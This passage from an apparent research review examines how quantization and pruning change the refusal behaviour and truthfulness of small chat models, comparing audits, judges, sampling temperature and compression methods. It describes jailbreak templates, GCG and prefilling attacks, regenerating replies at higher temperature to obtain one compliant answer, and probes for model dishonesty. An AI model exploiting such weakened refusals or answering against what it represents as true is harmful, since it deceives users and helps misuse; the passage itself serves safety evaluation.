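The audit has since grown. Kaya describes it as covering 66 quantized builds and reports that no method was consistently the safest. Al Hakim and colleagues add that the audit's larger models behaved more similarly across methods than its smaller ones.

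### Korean, Arabic and replies that make no sense

Al Hakim and colleagues asked whether the results hold outside English. They tested Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with five methods. AWQ and GPTQ store weights at 4 bits. The other three, SmoothQuant, FP8 and LLM.int8(), use 8 bits for both weights and activations. For the multilingual part they sent harmful requests from MultiJail, a set with versions in several languages, drew three replies to each and had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite label them. The shares of safe replies for the originals and the 4-bit builds were:

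| Model | Build | English (%) | Korean (%) | Arabic (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-7B | original | 92.9 | 50.9 | 57.1 |
| Gemma-7B | AWQ | 93.7 | 45.3 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-7B | GPTQ | 93.4 | 43.9 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | original | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ | 78.7 | 6.9 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | original | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AWQ | 87.7 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
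| Qwen2.5-7B | GPTQ | 87.0 | 74.5 | 72.3 |

Averaged over the six 4-bit builds, the safe share fell by 0.9 points in English, 5.7 in Korean and 6.5 in Arabic. GPTQ appeared harmless to Qwen2.5-7B in English but lowered its safe share by 9 points in Arabic, a drop that an English-only audit would have missed. The 8-bit builds lost much less, about 1 to 1.5 points on average in Korean and Arabic, excluding a failed build of Gemma-7B.

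The gap between languages has at least two possible causes. Developers do less safety training in languages other than English, so refusals in those languages may have smaller margins and flip more easily. The tuning sample may also matter. Al Hakim and colleagues followed each method's original recipe, and AWQ and GPTQ normally use mostly English text, so these methods may preserve English behaviour best. FP8 and LLM.int8() need no tuning sample and did better in Korean and Arabic, but they also used twice as many bits. Quantizing the same model with Korean text would be a simple way to separate the two explanations.

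The gap between languages was often larger than the effect of quantization. The uncompressed Llama gave safe replies to 83% of the English requests and 15% of the Korean ones. Some of the replies not rated safe may not have been harmful, because the judge could also label a reply invalid if it was nonsensical or unrelated to the request.

That category mattered most for the failed build, Gemma-7B quantized with SmoothQuant, which produced almost nothing but invalid replies. Al Hakim and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of Gemma's architecture, in which very large activations appear suddenly and ruin 8-bit rounding. Their results still give the build an attack success rate of 100% on both Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests that a model should decline, and HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, compared with 5.4% and 9.3% for the original model. Without the explanation, the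 build would look like the most dangerous model in the study, although it was unusable. Al Hakim and colleagues rightly left it out of their later analyses.

Incoherent text can also make a model look safer than it is. For example, automatic classifiers found almost no toxicity in the output of pruned models that had stopped writing English. In both cases, the scoring method had to give nonsense one of its usual ratings.

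Partial damage is harder to notice. Kharinaev and colleagues' 2-bit version of Llama wrote gibberish or repeated itself in about 6% of its replies. The share of unsafe replies rose by 6.1 percentage points with these invalid replies counted as neither safe nor unsafe, but would have risen by 11.7 points if they were counted as failed refusals. Audits therefore need to report invalid replies separately.

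### Quality as a stand-in for safety

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether a quantized model that holds up on general quality tests, which are automatic and inexpensive to run, still needs safety tests. It covers 51 model-format pairs, including six baselines. The six models, which have between 1.2 and 7.6 billion parameters, are two sizes of Llama 3.2, two of Qwen2.5, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B. The formats are GGUF files from 16 bits down to 2, plus five AWQ and six GPTQ builds at 4 bits.

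Each build answered 735 ordinary prompts, including requests for summaries, questions and coding tasks. Kadadekar scored the answers mainly with BERTScore, which measures how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer. Each build also received 100 plain harmful requests from AdvBench and 120 jailbreaks, which are harmful requests written to get around refusal. Kadadekar put a build on a danger list if its quality fell by no more than 2 points but its refusal rate fell by at least 10.

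Nine builds met the definition, with refusal rates that fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of them were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. The other four AWQ and GPTQ builds also refused less, but their text got worse too, so a quality check would have caught them. The largest drop was in the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate fell 68 points while its BERTScore rose by 8.5. Someone who tested safety only if quality had dropped would have approved it.

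Kadadekar supports the same conclusion with correlations. For each of 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation across a model's builds was positive in some of the six models and negative in others. Nearly all the pairings would split this way even if quality and safety were unrelated and the sign of each model's correlation were random, because all six signs would then agree in only about one in 32 pairings. The result does show that quality was not a dependable warning sign for safety in these models, but not that the two really move in opposite directions in any of them.

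Other audits also found changes in refusals that were not apparent from the usual scores. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts, quantizing the attention cache instead of the weights, and found no bit width that was safe for every model. In one setting, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

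SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test on topics such as ethics, crime and health, can fail to detect a rise in unsafe replies. In Kharinaev and colleagues' tests, the original Llama-3.1-8B and the abliterated copy both scored 73.9%, although the copy gave five times as many unsafe replies. Al Hakim and colleagues found the opposite with a GPTQ build of the same model, whose SafetyBench score fell from 76.5% to 34.7% while its attack success rate on HEx-PHI rose only from 9.7% to 11.0%. Recognizing the safe option in a list and declining a harmful request are evidently different abilities, and compression can damage one without the other.

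### An audit that found little harm

Prasad and Pal (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in the same month, June 2026, in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, each at six sampling temperatures. A panel of six judges labelled the replies, which numbered about 322,000, or roughly 2,000 for each combination of model, precision and temperature.

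At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantization, where it rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. A model that already fulfils almost a fifth of harmful requests probably refuses many others only narrowly, so ordinary rounding error can be expected to weaken its refusals the most.

Prasad and Pal conclude that standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models. Kadadekar considers AWQ and GPTQ unsafe to approve without direct safety tests. These recommendations are compatible, but the measurements conflict. Refusal fell by 14 to 62 points in all five of Kadadekar's AWQ builds, while seven of Prasad and Pal's nine showed no increase in successful attacks.

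### Sampling temperature

Prasad and Pal found a larger problem in the way a model chooses its words. When a chat service samples its replies, the temperature controls how random each choice of token is. At temperature 0 the model always takes its top option. For a model choosing between "I can't" and "Sure" with a margin of *m* in favour of refusing, the chance that it refuses at temperature *T* is

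1 / (1 + e^(−*m*/*T*))

With a margin of 0.3, the model refuses every time at temperature 0, 65% of the time at 0.5 and 57% of the time at 1. A user who sends the request five times at temperature 1 has a 94% chance of getting at least one compliant start. Even with a margin of 2.0, that chance is 47%. Average compliance may barely change, because at higher temperatures the model will also sometimes refuse requests that it narrowly answers at temperature 0.

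Prasad and Pal report that raising the temperature to 1 changed the average attack success rate only modestly, but their measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% in vulnerable models. Temperature and quantization did not systematically reinforce each other, and their combined effect was mostly smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025), which tested four models on 876 harmful prompts, found the same difference between averages and single decisions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1, and the other models showed similar patterns. Yet compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, possibly because the more random replies were too incoherent to help.

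A higher temperature seems to increase harmful replies on average in some models but not in others. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 and found more harmful replies at 0.7 in every Llama-based model but no clear effect in Mistral-based ones. The direction of the effect can also vary between requests. *Q-resafe* (2025) gives an example in which lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 turned a refusal into compliance.

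*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) ranks quantization above output sampling as an influence on safety, the reverse of Prasad and Pal's ranking, because 4-bit weights tended to reduce safety while sampling rarely did. But it bases this ranking on average attack success rates in experiments that also changed the prompts at random. When the prompts were left unchanged, a higher temperature did make attacks succeed more often. A user who can regenerate answers needs only one harmful answer, so for that kind of misuse the instability that Prasad and Pal measured matters more than the average.

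If a tester samples one reply per request from each build at a nonzero temperature, a change between refusing and complying could come from either sampling or quantization. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this noise, but it also hides how often the model would comply in a chat service that samples at a higher temperature. To get a comparison that is both clean and realistic, the tester has to sample several replies per request.

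### Why the two audits disagree

Both audits used AWQ at 4 bits on small chat models, so the difference needs an explanation. The easiest candidate to check is the scoring. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a longer account from a research project on consumer hardware, has figures that match Kadadekar's and shows where they come from. The falls of 12 to 68 points are keyword counts. A program searched the replies for about 15 refusal phrases, and it missed common wordings such as "I can't". A judge, Gemma 3 12B, labelled the replies too. For seven of the nine builds on the danger list, the two methods compare as follows:

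| Build | Fall in refusals by keywords (points) | Fall by judge (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | 68.2 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | 61.8 | 37.4 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | 55.5 | 28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | 12.3 | 3.7 |

The last two builds would not be on the list if it were based on the judge's labels. The two methods also disagreed sharply about the 2-bit Q2_K file of Llama-3.2-1B, which is not on the list. Its refusal rate was 36.8% by keywords and 97.7% by the judge's labels, apparently because the build had started to refuse in different words.

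Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 items. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and no build left the danger list. This is good evidence that the two judges measure the same thing, but it doesn't support listing the two k-quant builds, because the drops that put them on the list match the keyword counts. For the AWQ and GPTQ builds in the table, the judge's labels still show losses of 22 to 44 points. Scoring therefore explains some of the conflict between the results, but a large part remains unexplained.

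Judges can also miss harmful replies. In Kaya's tests of Qwen2.5-3B, with replies prefilled with the first words of a compliant answer, the judge labeled 21.1% of replies harmful, compared with 38.3% under human labeling. Many replies opened like a refusal, began to comply and then hit the length limit, and the judge tended not to flag these as harmful. If Prasad and Pal's six judges made similar mistakes, their audit would understate the harm, but it would hide a difference between formats only if the judges missed more harm on quantized builds.

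The studies also measured different outcomes. Kadadekar counted refusals, while Prasad and Pal counted successful attacks, so rambling replies would lower Kadadekar's figure without raising Prasad and Pal's.

Model size probably affects how much refusal a quantized model loses. In Kadadekar's audit, refusal measured by keywords fell by 21 to 68 points in the AWQ and GPTQ builds of models under 4 billion parameters, and by 12 to 19 points in those of the 7B models. But size cannot explain why Al Hakim and colleagues found almost no change in English, because they tested the same Qwen2.5-7B with the same two methods. Its attack success rate rose by 1.3 points with AWQ and 2.3 with GPTQ on HEx-PHI, and by less than half a point on Do-Not-Answer. Kadadekar's builds of that model lost 14 and 19 points of refusal.

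The quality of the individual build is a better candidate explanation. Quantization software sometimes produces a bad file without any error message. Kaya made a GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B but excluded it because it had plainly failed. On average, it gave each token of the original model's harmless replies about 11,000 times less probability than the original did. Kadadekar used the default settings of two common tools, AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ. A total failure like Kaya's would have shown up in Kadadekar's quality scores, but a milder fault might not have.

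The most worrying difference is that, for the AWQ and GPTQ builds, both the weights and the software changed between "before" and "after". According to Banterhearts, these builds ran in the Transformers library, while the GGUF files, including the 16-bit originals used as the baseline, ran in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp. Software matters because a chat model's input should follow a particular template, with markers that show where the user's turn starts and ends. Ollama normally adds the template automatically, but with Transformers the tester's code has to apply it. A missing or slightly different template can weaken refusal even in an unquantized model.

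The quality scores give some reason to suspect that something other than quantization changed the replies. On Llama-3.2-1B, the AWQ and GPTQ builds scored about 26 and 27 points higher than the original on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text. Rounding error is unlikely to make a model that much better at ordinary tasks. A more likely explanation is that different software or a different template changed the form of the replies. Banterhearts suggests that quality rose because the builds were complying with harmful requests at length, but Kadadekar measured quality on ordinary prompts, such as summaries and coding tasks, where there was nothing to refuse. Running the 16-bit models in Transformers on the same 220 requests would show how much of the fall in refusals also came from a change in software or template.

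The lack of a 16-bit baseline for the two 7B models is a smaller problem. Kadadekar compared their builds with 8-bit versions instead, and in the models that had both 16-bit and 8-bit versions, going to 8 bits changed the judged refusal rate by at most 2.6 points.

Prompts and tuning samples probably contribute less. Kadadekar's 220 requests per build are too few to reliably detect a loss of 12 points, since Banterhearts puts the smallest reliably detectable effect at 18.3 points. The losses of 40 points or more are well above that threshold. In Singh's experiments, a new tuning sample could reverse the ranking of AWQ and GPTQ, but it moved scores by only a few points. Those scores measured knowledge and mathematics, so refusal may be more sensitive to the sample.

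The k-quant results are the most trustworthy part of Kadadekar's audit, because the original and compressed files ran in the same software. They are also reassuring, since by the judge's labels no Q4_K_M build's refusal rate differed from the original's by more than 2.7 points. Kaya likewise compared each Q4_K_M file with a 16-bit original in the same program, and found refusal unchanged in the two models tested. The AWQ and GPTQ results are a reason to test such builds directly, but they don't yet establish how much these methods usually reduce refusal.

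### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

An audit of this kind measures the difference between two complete systems. To attribute the difference to quantization, the tester has to keep everything else the same, including the software, the template and the decoding settings. A useful check is to run the original model twice. Kaya did this with 100 requests to each of two models and got identical text both times, so the software was adding no noise.

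A second check uses an 8-bit build, which should behave almost like the original. Kaya's 8-bit builds reproduced only 7–35% of the original replies word for word, and the judge's label changed on 3–10% of requests. But the labels changed in both directions, and the overall rate of harmful replies did not shift detectably. Counting only the refusals that turned into compliance would have made these builds look less safe than the originals.

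A lower attack success rate is also ambiguous, because the build may have become better at recognizing harmful requests, more reluctant in general or less capable of helping. Kaya's 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks than the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Some of the seven models in which Prasad and Pal found no increase in successful attacks may also refuse more harmless requests, but only a test of over-refusal could show this.

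Even a well-controlled audit can detect a real shift in refusal without identifying its cause. The model's refusal might be fragile enough that any weight change of that size would weaken it, in which case the model needs better safety training. Or the damage might come from the specific pattern of rounding errors in one build, in which case another 4-bit build of the same model could be fine and only the quantizer needs to change. Telling these causes apart requires an experiment, like Kaya's, that changes the weights by the same amount in a different pattern.

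## Refusal before and after pruning

Quantization changes nearly every weight slightly, while pruning deletes some weights or whole layers and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers have seen pruned models refuse more often than the original, less often, or about as often, depending largely on how much of the model was removed.

### Errors on chosen weights

In the first-order estimate of the change in the margin, Σ *g*·*e*, the error on a removed weight *w* is −*w*. Suppose 1,000 small weights each add 0.001 to the margin in favour of refusing a request. Rounding makes some of them larger and others smaller, so most of the effect cancels. Removing all of them lowers the margin by 1.0, enough to flip a refusal with a margin of 0.3. If the same weights had favoured complying, removing them would have made the refusal firmer, so pruning can weaken or strengthen refusal.

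The effect of pruning also depends on how much is removed. If the weights follow a bell curve, pruning the smallest 20% removes only about 0.4% of the sum of their squares, and pruning the smallest half removes about 7%. By the same measure, the error from 4-bit round-to-nearest in blocks of 32 is about 0.8%, so light pruning disturbs the weights less than 4-bit rounding does, and 50% pruning disturbs them much more. Removing a layer deletes everything it would have added to the activations, which is too large a change for the first-order estimate.

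Pruning methods differ in how they choose which weights to remove. Wanda scores weights using a sample that is usually web text, so a weight that matters only for refusals can get a low score and be removed. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, argue that pruning harms refusal in this way, but their experiment measured only the models' replies, so it cannot show which weights were responsible.

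A test of bias provides better evidence that the choice of weights matters. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) asked three pruned chat models 12,148 questions about social groups. The text never contained the answer, so the right response was to decline to choose. Removing 30% of Mistral-7B's weights at random raised its perplexity from 4.37 to 41,554 and left it choosing among the three options roughly at chance. Removing 50% with Wanda raised perplexity only to 4.52, but increased the share of stereotyped answers from 28.2% to 51.9%. Pruning the other two models in the same way hardly changed their share of stereotyped answers, although their perplexity rose much more.

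### Light pruning and jailbreaks

In an early study, *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) found that pruning could strengthen refusal. They applied Wanda to three 7-billion-parameter chat models. They wrote 225 harmful tasks and put each into ten jailbreak templates, such as a role-play as a character with no restrictions. Llama-2 Chat's refusals rose by an average of 8.5% across five categories of harm. Vicuna 1.3 improved moderately, and Mistral Instruct v0.2, the least safe of the three, hardly changed.

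Hasan and colleagues say that pruning 10–30% of weights helps, but in their detailed results the benefit peaked at 20%, and at 30% Llama-2 Chat resisted fewer jailbreaks than it did before pruning. These percentages refer only to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens and hold about a third of the model's weights, so the best version had lost only 6–7% of its total weights. Pruning the other layers, or all layers, helped less.

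They explain this by saying that pruning acts as a regularizer, meaning that it removes details the model has fitted too closely to its training data and so helps it handle unfamiliar prompts. To look for signs of this in Llama-2 Chat, they measured how much of the attention from the harmful task's words went to other words of the task rather than to the surrounding template. This share peaked at 20% pruning, as refusal did. The pruned model also assigned lower probability to the templates than the original did, when compared on tasks that both models rated equally probable without a template. In a separate experiment with linear regression, Wanda reduced the error on new data in 11 of 12 settings, by at most about 2%.

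These results fit the explanation but don't establish it. Some other effect of pruning could have changed both the attention measure and refusal, and Hasan and colleagues compared them at only a few pruning levels. The pruned model was also slightly worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text, with perplexity rising from 6.94 to 7.16, so its higher perplexity on jailbreak templates could be a sign of mild damage.

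Over-refusal is an equally plausible explanation, since a model that has become more likely to refuse role-play might also refuse a harmless request to speak as a pirate. Hasan and colleagues sent no harmless requests that could test this.

Loss of ability is a less likely but possible explanation. The judge counted irrelevant or inadequate attempts as successful jailbreaks, so gibberish would have lowered the measured refusal rate. At 20% pruning, Llama-2 Chat's MMLU score fell only from 48.3% to 47.5% and its GSM8K score from 19.7% to 18.2%. In one published example, the pruned model still adopted the requested persona and then refused in character. But none of the benchmarks directly tested instruction following, which jailbreaks depend on. Von Rad and colleagues later pruned Llama-3.1-8B much more heavily, removing about half of its attention weights. The model kept 93% of its score on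 knowledge tests but only 28% on instruction following.

Two further tests by Hasan and colleagues provide little additional evidence. When they put AdvBench requests into their templates, the original Llama-2 Chat already refused 5,699 of 5,720, and the version pruned by 20% refused seven more. They also tried GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of text to append to a request, on ten requests per version. It succeeded four times against the original, five times at 10% pruning, four at 20%, never at 30%, and four at 40%. They report a *p*-value of 0.03 for the 30% result, but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives 0.09.

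### Removing layers and retraining

Removing layers does far more damage. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026, *What Breaks and What Comes Back*) took four chat models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters and removed the layers that changed the direction of the activations least: two of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, four of 24 in SmolLM2-1.7B, and seven of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They then sent each model 100 unsafe and 100 harmless requests from XSTest, a set whose harmless requests sound dangerous.

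The original models refused between 66% and 97% of the unsafe requests, and the pruned ones between 29% and 51%. Refusal of harmless requests also fell, at least in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Dhoka and colleagues report a balanced score, which averages the refusal rate on unsafe requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones. Combined with the range for unsafe requests, Qwen's score implies that its refusal of harmless requests fell from 51% to somewhere between 12% and 35%. The four pruned models had balanced scores of about 0.57 to 0.72, where random decisions would score 0.5, so they still refused unsafe requests more often than harmless ones.

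These figures do not measure how much harmful help the models gave. A program counted a reply as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 phrases, and counted every other reply, including nonsense, as compliance. The program's labels matched a human's on 92% of 240 replies, but nobody checked whether the compliant replies were harmful. Many of those were probably useless, because the pruned models had lost at least 93% of their scores in mathematics and calling software functions.

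To repair the damage, Dhoka and colleagues had each original model answer new prompts in six areas, including safety, and trained its pruned copy on those answers. After training on a million tokens divided equally among the areas, Qwen regained its tendency to over-refuse and declined 59% of harmless requests. With 4.48 million tokens, it declined 52%. An automated method instead divided the million tokens based on the recovery predicted from short trial runs, and allocated none to safety. That version refused only 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones.

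| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Balanced score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 97 | 51 | 0.73 |
| Pruned, retrained by the automated plan | 50 | 6 | 0.72 |

Qwen's behaviour changed much more than the balanced score suggests. Signal detection theory separates the ability to distinguish two kinds of case from the threshold for saying yes, which here means refusing. The measure of this ability, *d*′, is Φ⁻¹(share of unsafe requests refused) − Φ⁻¹(share of harmless requests refused), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It is about 1.9 for the original Qwen and 1.6 for the retrained one. The main change was therefore a higher threshold for refusing, with a smaller loss in the ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones.

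A third division of the training tokens gave each area a share in proportion to its damage. Qwen then refused 9% of harmless requests and about 68% of unsafe ones (the second figure is calculated from its balanced score). Its *d*′ was 1.8, close to the original model's. Retraining can therefore unintentionally change how readily a model refuses, and the result depends partly on the mix of training text.

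More retraining does not necessarily restore refusal. Von Rad and colleagues tested two Minitron models, which Nvidia made by removing about half of Llama-3.1-8B and training the remainder to imitate the original on about 94 billion tokens. Each refused only 36% of requests in a misuse test, compared with 87% for the original, probably because few of those tokens came from examples of refusal.

### Pruning against quantization

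A fair comparison of pruning and quantization must hold something equal, such as memory, speed or accuracy. Memory is the easiest to calculate. If a file stores only the remaining 16-bit weights plus a one-bit flag for every position, 50% pruning takes 0.5 × 16 + 1 = 9 bits per original weight, slightly more than 8-bit quantization. Matching a 4.5-bit format would require removing 78% of the weights.

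Most software doesn't get pruned models down to even 9 bits per weight, because it stores each zero as an ordinary number. In 2024, Yang and colleagues compared 50% pruning mainly with 8-bit quantization, which was meant to save about the same amount of space. But the Llama-3-8B file stayed at 14.96 GB after pruning with Wanda or SparseGPT, while 8-bit quantization reduced it to about 8.6 GB. Quantization also preserved more of the models' accuracy and trustworthiness, though the benchmark tested only truthfulness and resistance to misleading text under trustworthiness, not refusal.

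Von Rad and colleagues tested refusal in builds of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how fast each Llama build processed text and the share of misuse requests it refused.

| Build | File (GB) | Tokens per second | MMLU (%) | Misuse refused (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit original | 14.96 | 41,498 | 61.4 | 87.0 |
| Wanda, 50% | 14.96 | 42,337 | 40.6 | 77.9 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 14.96 | 42,440 | 48.3 | 80.1 |
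| Wanda, two of every four | 14.96 | 71,194 | 27.6 | 59.5 |
| SparseGPT, two of every four | 14.96 | 72,531 | 28.3 | 68.3 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 8.50 | 55,109 | 58.8 | 87.3 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5.40 | 38,150 | 61.2 | 87.1 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 5.40 | 41,562 | 61.4 | 88.7 |

The 4-bit builds took up about a third as much memory as the pruned ones and refused more misuse. The GPTQ build ran at about the same speed as the two builds with 50% of weights removed in arbitrary places, and it also refused more misuse than they did. Only the two-of-every-four pruning pattern was much faster, and it reduced refusal the most. The speed test used 1,024 tokens of input and only 16 of output. Longer replies would probably favour the 4-bit builds, which fetch less data from memory for each new token.

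None of Llama's pruned builds matched the quantized ones on accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B came closer, scoring 67.0% on MMLU after 50% pruning with Wanda and 70.8% after 4-bit AWQ. It refused 85.9% of misuse requests with Wanda and 89.4% with AWQ, while the original model refused 91.0%. This gap in refusal is smaller than Llama's, which suggests that part of Llama's gap came from general damage to the model. Among Llama's four pruned builds, refusal fell in the same order as MMLU, so MMLU scores would have been some warning of the loss of refusal. They would not have been for the Minitron models, which scored 58.0% and 60.9% but refused little.

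The overall safety score in the same study does not show these losses. Llama with 50% of its weights removed by Wanda had 100.7% of the original model's score, because the score averages misuse, jailbreaks and over-refusal, and the pruned model did better on the last two. The jailbreak figures are doubtful. In the results table, 13 of the 19 match a misuse figure to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The classifier that labelled the jailbreak replies also agreed with humans on only 8 of 13 sampled items, compared with all 13 for misuse. Von Rad and colleagues' finding that GPTQ weakens safety in both models is based mainly on those jailbreak figures.

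Lighter pruning does less harm to refusal. Li and colleagues sent the same 100 harmful requests to six chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each quantized to 8 and 4 bits and pruned by 10% and 20% with the magnitude method. They report how many labels changed and how many of those changes were from refusal to compliance. Subtracting one from the other gives the changes toward refusal, which their discussion leaves out. The averages over the six models are:

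| Build | Changed to compliance | Changed to refusal | Net change in refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit | 3.2 | 4.0 | +0.8 |
| 4-bit (NF4) | 5.7 | 7.7 | +2.0 |
| 10% pruned | 4.7 | 5.8 | +1.2 |
| 20% pruned | 7.3 | 6.7 | −0.7 |

The refusal rate hardly changed on average, although Li and colleagues conclude that compression systematically weakens safety. Their labels are also crude, because they counted any reply containing a word such as "illegal" or "harmful" as a refusal, even if the word appeared in a warning attached to full instructions. The clearest result is that pruning 20% of the weights changed about as many answers as 4-bit quantization but would save much less memory, only about 14% even with efficient storage, compared with roughly 70% for 4 bits.

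All these refusal results come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Von Rad and colleagues found that 50% pruning lowered GSM8K scores by 22 to 25 points for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, but by only 5 to 7 points for a 70-billion-parameter model. They did not run the refusal tests on the larger model.

### A compressed large model or a small one

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, recommend compressing a larger model rather than choosing one that was small to begin with when memory is limited. They scored ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness, but not refusal. Four chat models with about half a billion parameters or fewer averaged 45–52%, while 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 63–64%. These models needed roughly the same memory, since 1.5 billion weights at 4 bits take up about as much space as half a billion at 16 bits.

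The other results show that the advantage depended on which larger model was used. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B scored only about 55% even at full precision. Llama-3.2-1B scored 66.1% at full precision, well above the 55–56% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B builds, which need a similar amount of memory. The 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-3B scored 63.3% and 66.6%, about the same as full-precision Llama-3.2-1B.

Much of Llama-3.2-1B's lead over Qwen came from fairness, where it scored 70.8% against about 30%. A higher fairness score may be a sign of damage, since pruning two of every four weights in Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda raised its fairness score from 36% to 72% but lowered its ethics score from 81% to 60%. Meta also made Llama-3.2-1B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and then training it extensively, so it isn't purely a model that was small from the start.

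The closest comparison in von Rad and colleagues' results favours the quantized large model on refusal. The 4-bit builds of Llama-3.1-8B took up 5.4 GB and refused 87–89% of misuse requests, while the Minitron models took up about 8.5 GB and refused 36%. But the Minitron models were cut down from the same large model, and a model trained as a small chat model from the start could do much better. The result probably depends heavily on which small model is used, since the refusal rates of the four original models in Dhoka and colleagues' study, all under 2 billion parameters, differed by 31 points on the same unsafe requests.

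## Truthfulness and honesty in compressed models

A model that answers a question instead of refusing it may still answer falsely. TruthfulQA includes the question of what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. They pass harmlessly through the body, but according to an old wives' tale they grow in the stomach. A compressed model that repeats the tale may have lost the fact and be guessing, may represent the tale as true, or may be dishonest and represent it as false. These failures need different remedies. Supplying a reference document can make up for a lost fact, but it won't stop a model from giving answers it represents as false.

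### What the tests can tell apart

A model that has lost the correct fact will often repeat the popular misconception, so a lower score on TruthfulQA does not show that the model has become more gullible. When a model has to label statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" true or false, there is mostly no popular myth involved, so errors suggest that it has lost the fact or misread the sentence. Document-based tests include the answer in the text given to the model, so errors there mainly show that it failed to find or use the answer.

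None of these tests alone can distinguish dishonesty from ignorance, so researchers also compare the model's reply with the output of a probe, a small classifier trained to recognize true and false statements from the model's activations.

### Simple statements

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, tested quantized chat models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, a range that extends well beyond that of most work on refusal. They used statements on six topics, including the locations of cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols. Each statement also had a negated form, and other statements joined two claims with "both" or "either". Another set, CommonClaim, contains 4,450 looser claims written by GPT-3, such as the claim that crazy ants have taken over Cape Canaveral. The table gives the share of statements that the models labelled correctly.

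| Model | Build | Plain (%) | Negated (%) | "Both" (%) | CommonClaim (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | original | 97.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ, 4-bit | 95.1 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 96.8 | 93.4 | 94.9 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AQLM, 2-bit, one codebook | 85.1 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AQLM, 2-bit, two codebooks | 68.5 | 49.4 | 81.1 | 73.2 |
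| Llama-3.1-70B | original | 98.0 | 97.2 | 96.7 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | AWQ, 4-bit | 97.6 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | AQLM, 2-bit, one codebook | 97.2 | 94.8 | 93.4 | 75.4 |

At 4 bits the losses were mostly small. The clearest exception was an AWQ build of Qwen2.5-14B, whose accuracy on "both" statements fell from 91.8% to 73.7%. It still labelled 94.1% of the plain statements correctly, so it had kept most of the facts but had trouble combining them. A GPTQ build of the same model showed no such loss.

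Both 2-bit builds of Llama-3.1-8B use 16 bits for every eight weights, but one failed much more badly. Fu and colleagues write that it was the build with one codebook, but their results table shows the failure in the build with two. The table is probably right, because a two-codebook build of Mistral-7B failed in a similar way, falling from 86.2% to 52.7% on negated statements. One codebook of 65,536 freely chosen vectors is also more flexible than sums of vectors from two codebooks of 256.

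The two-codebook build scored 49.4% on negated statements, about what it would score by answering "True" every time. It was right on 81.1% of the "both" statements, which draw on the same facts, so it can't have lost most of those facts. The damage more likely affected how it handled the word "not" or how readily it answered "True".

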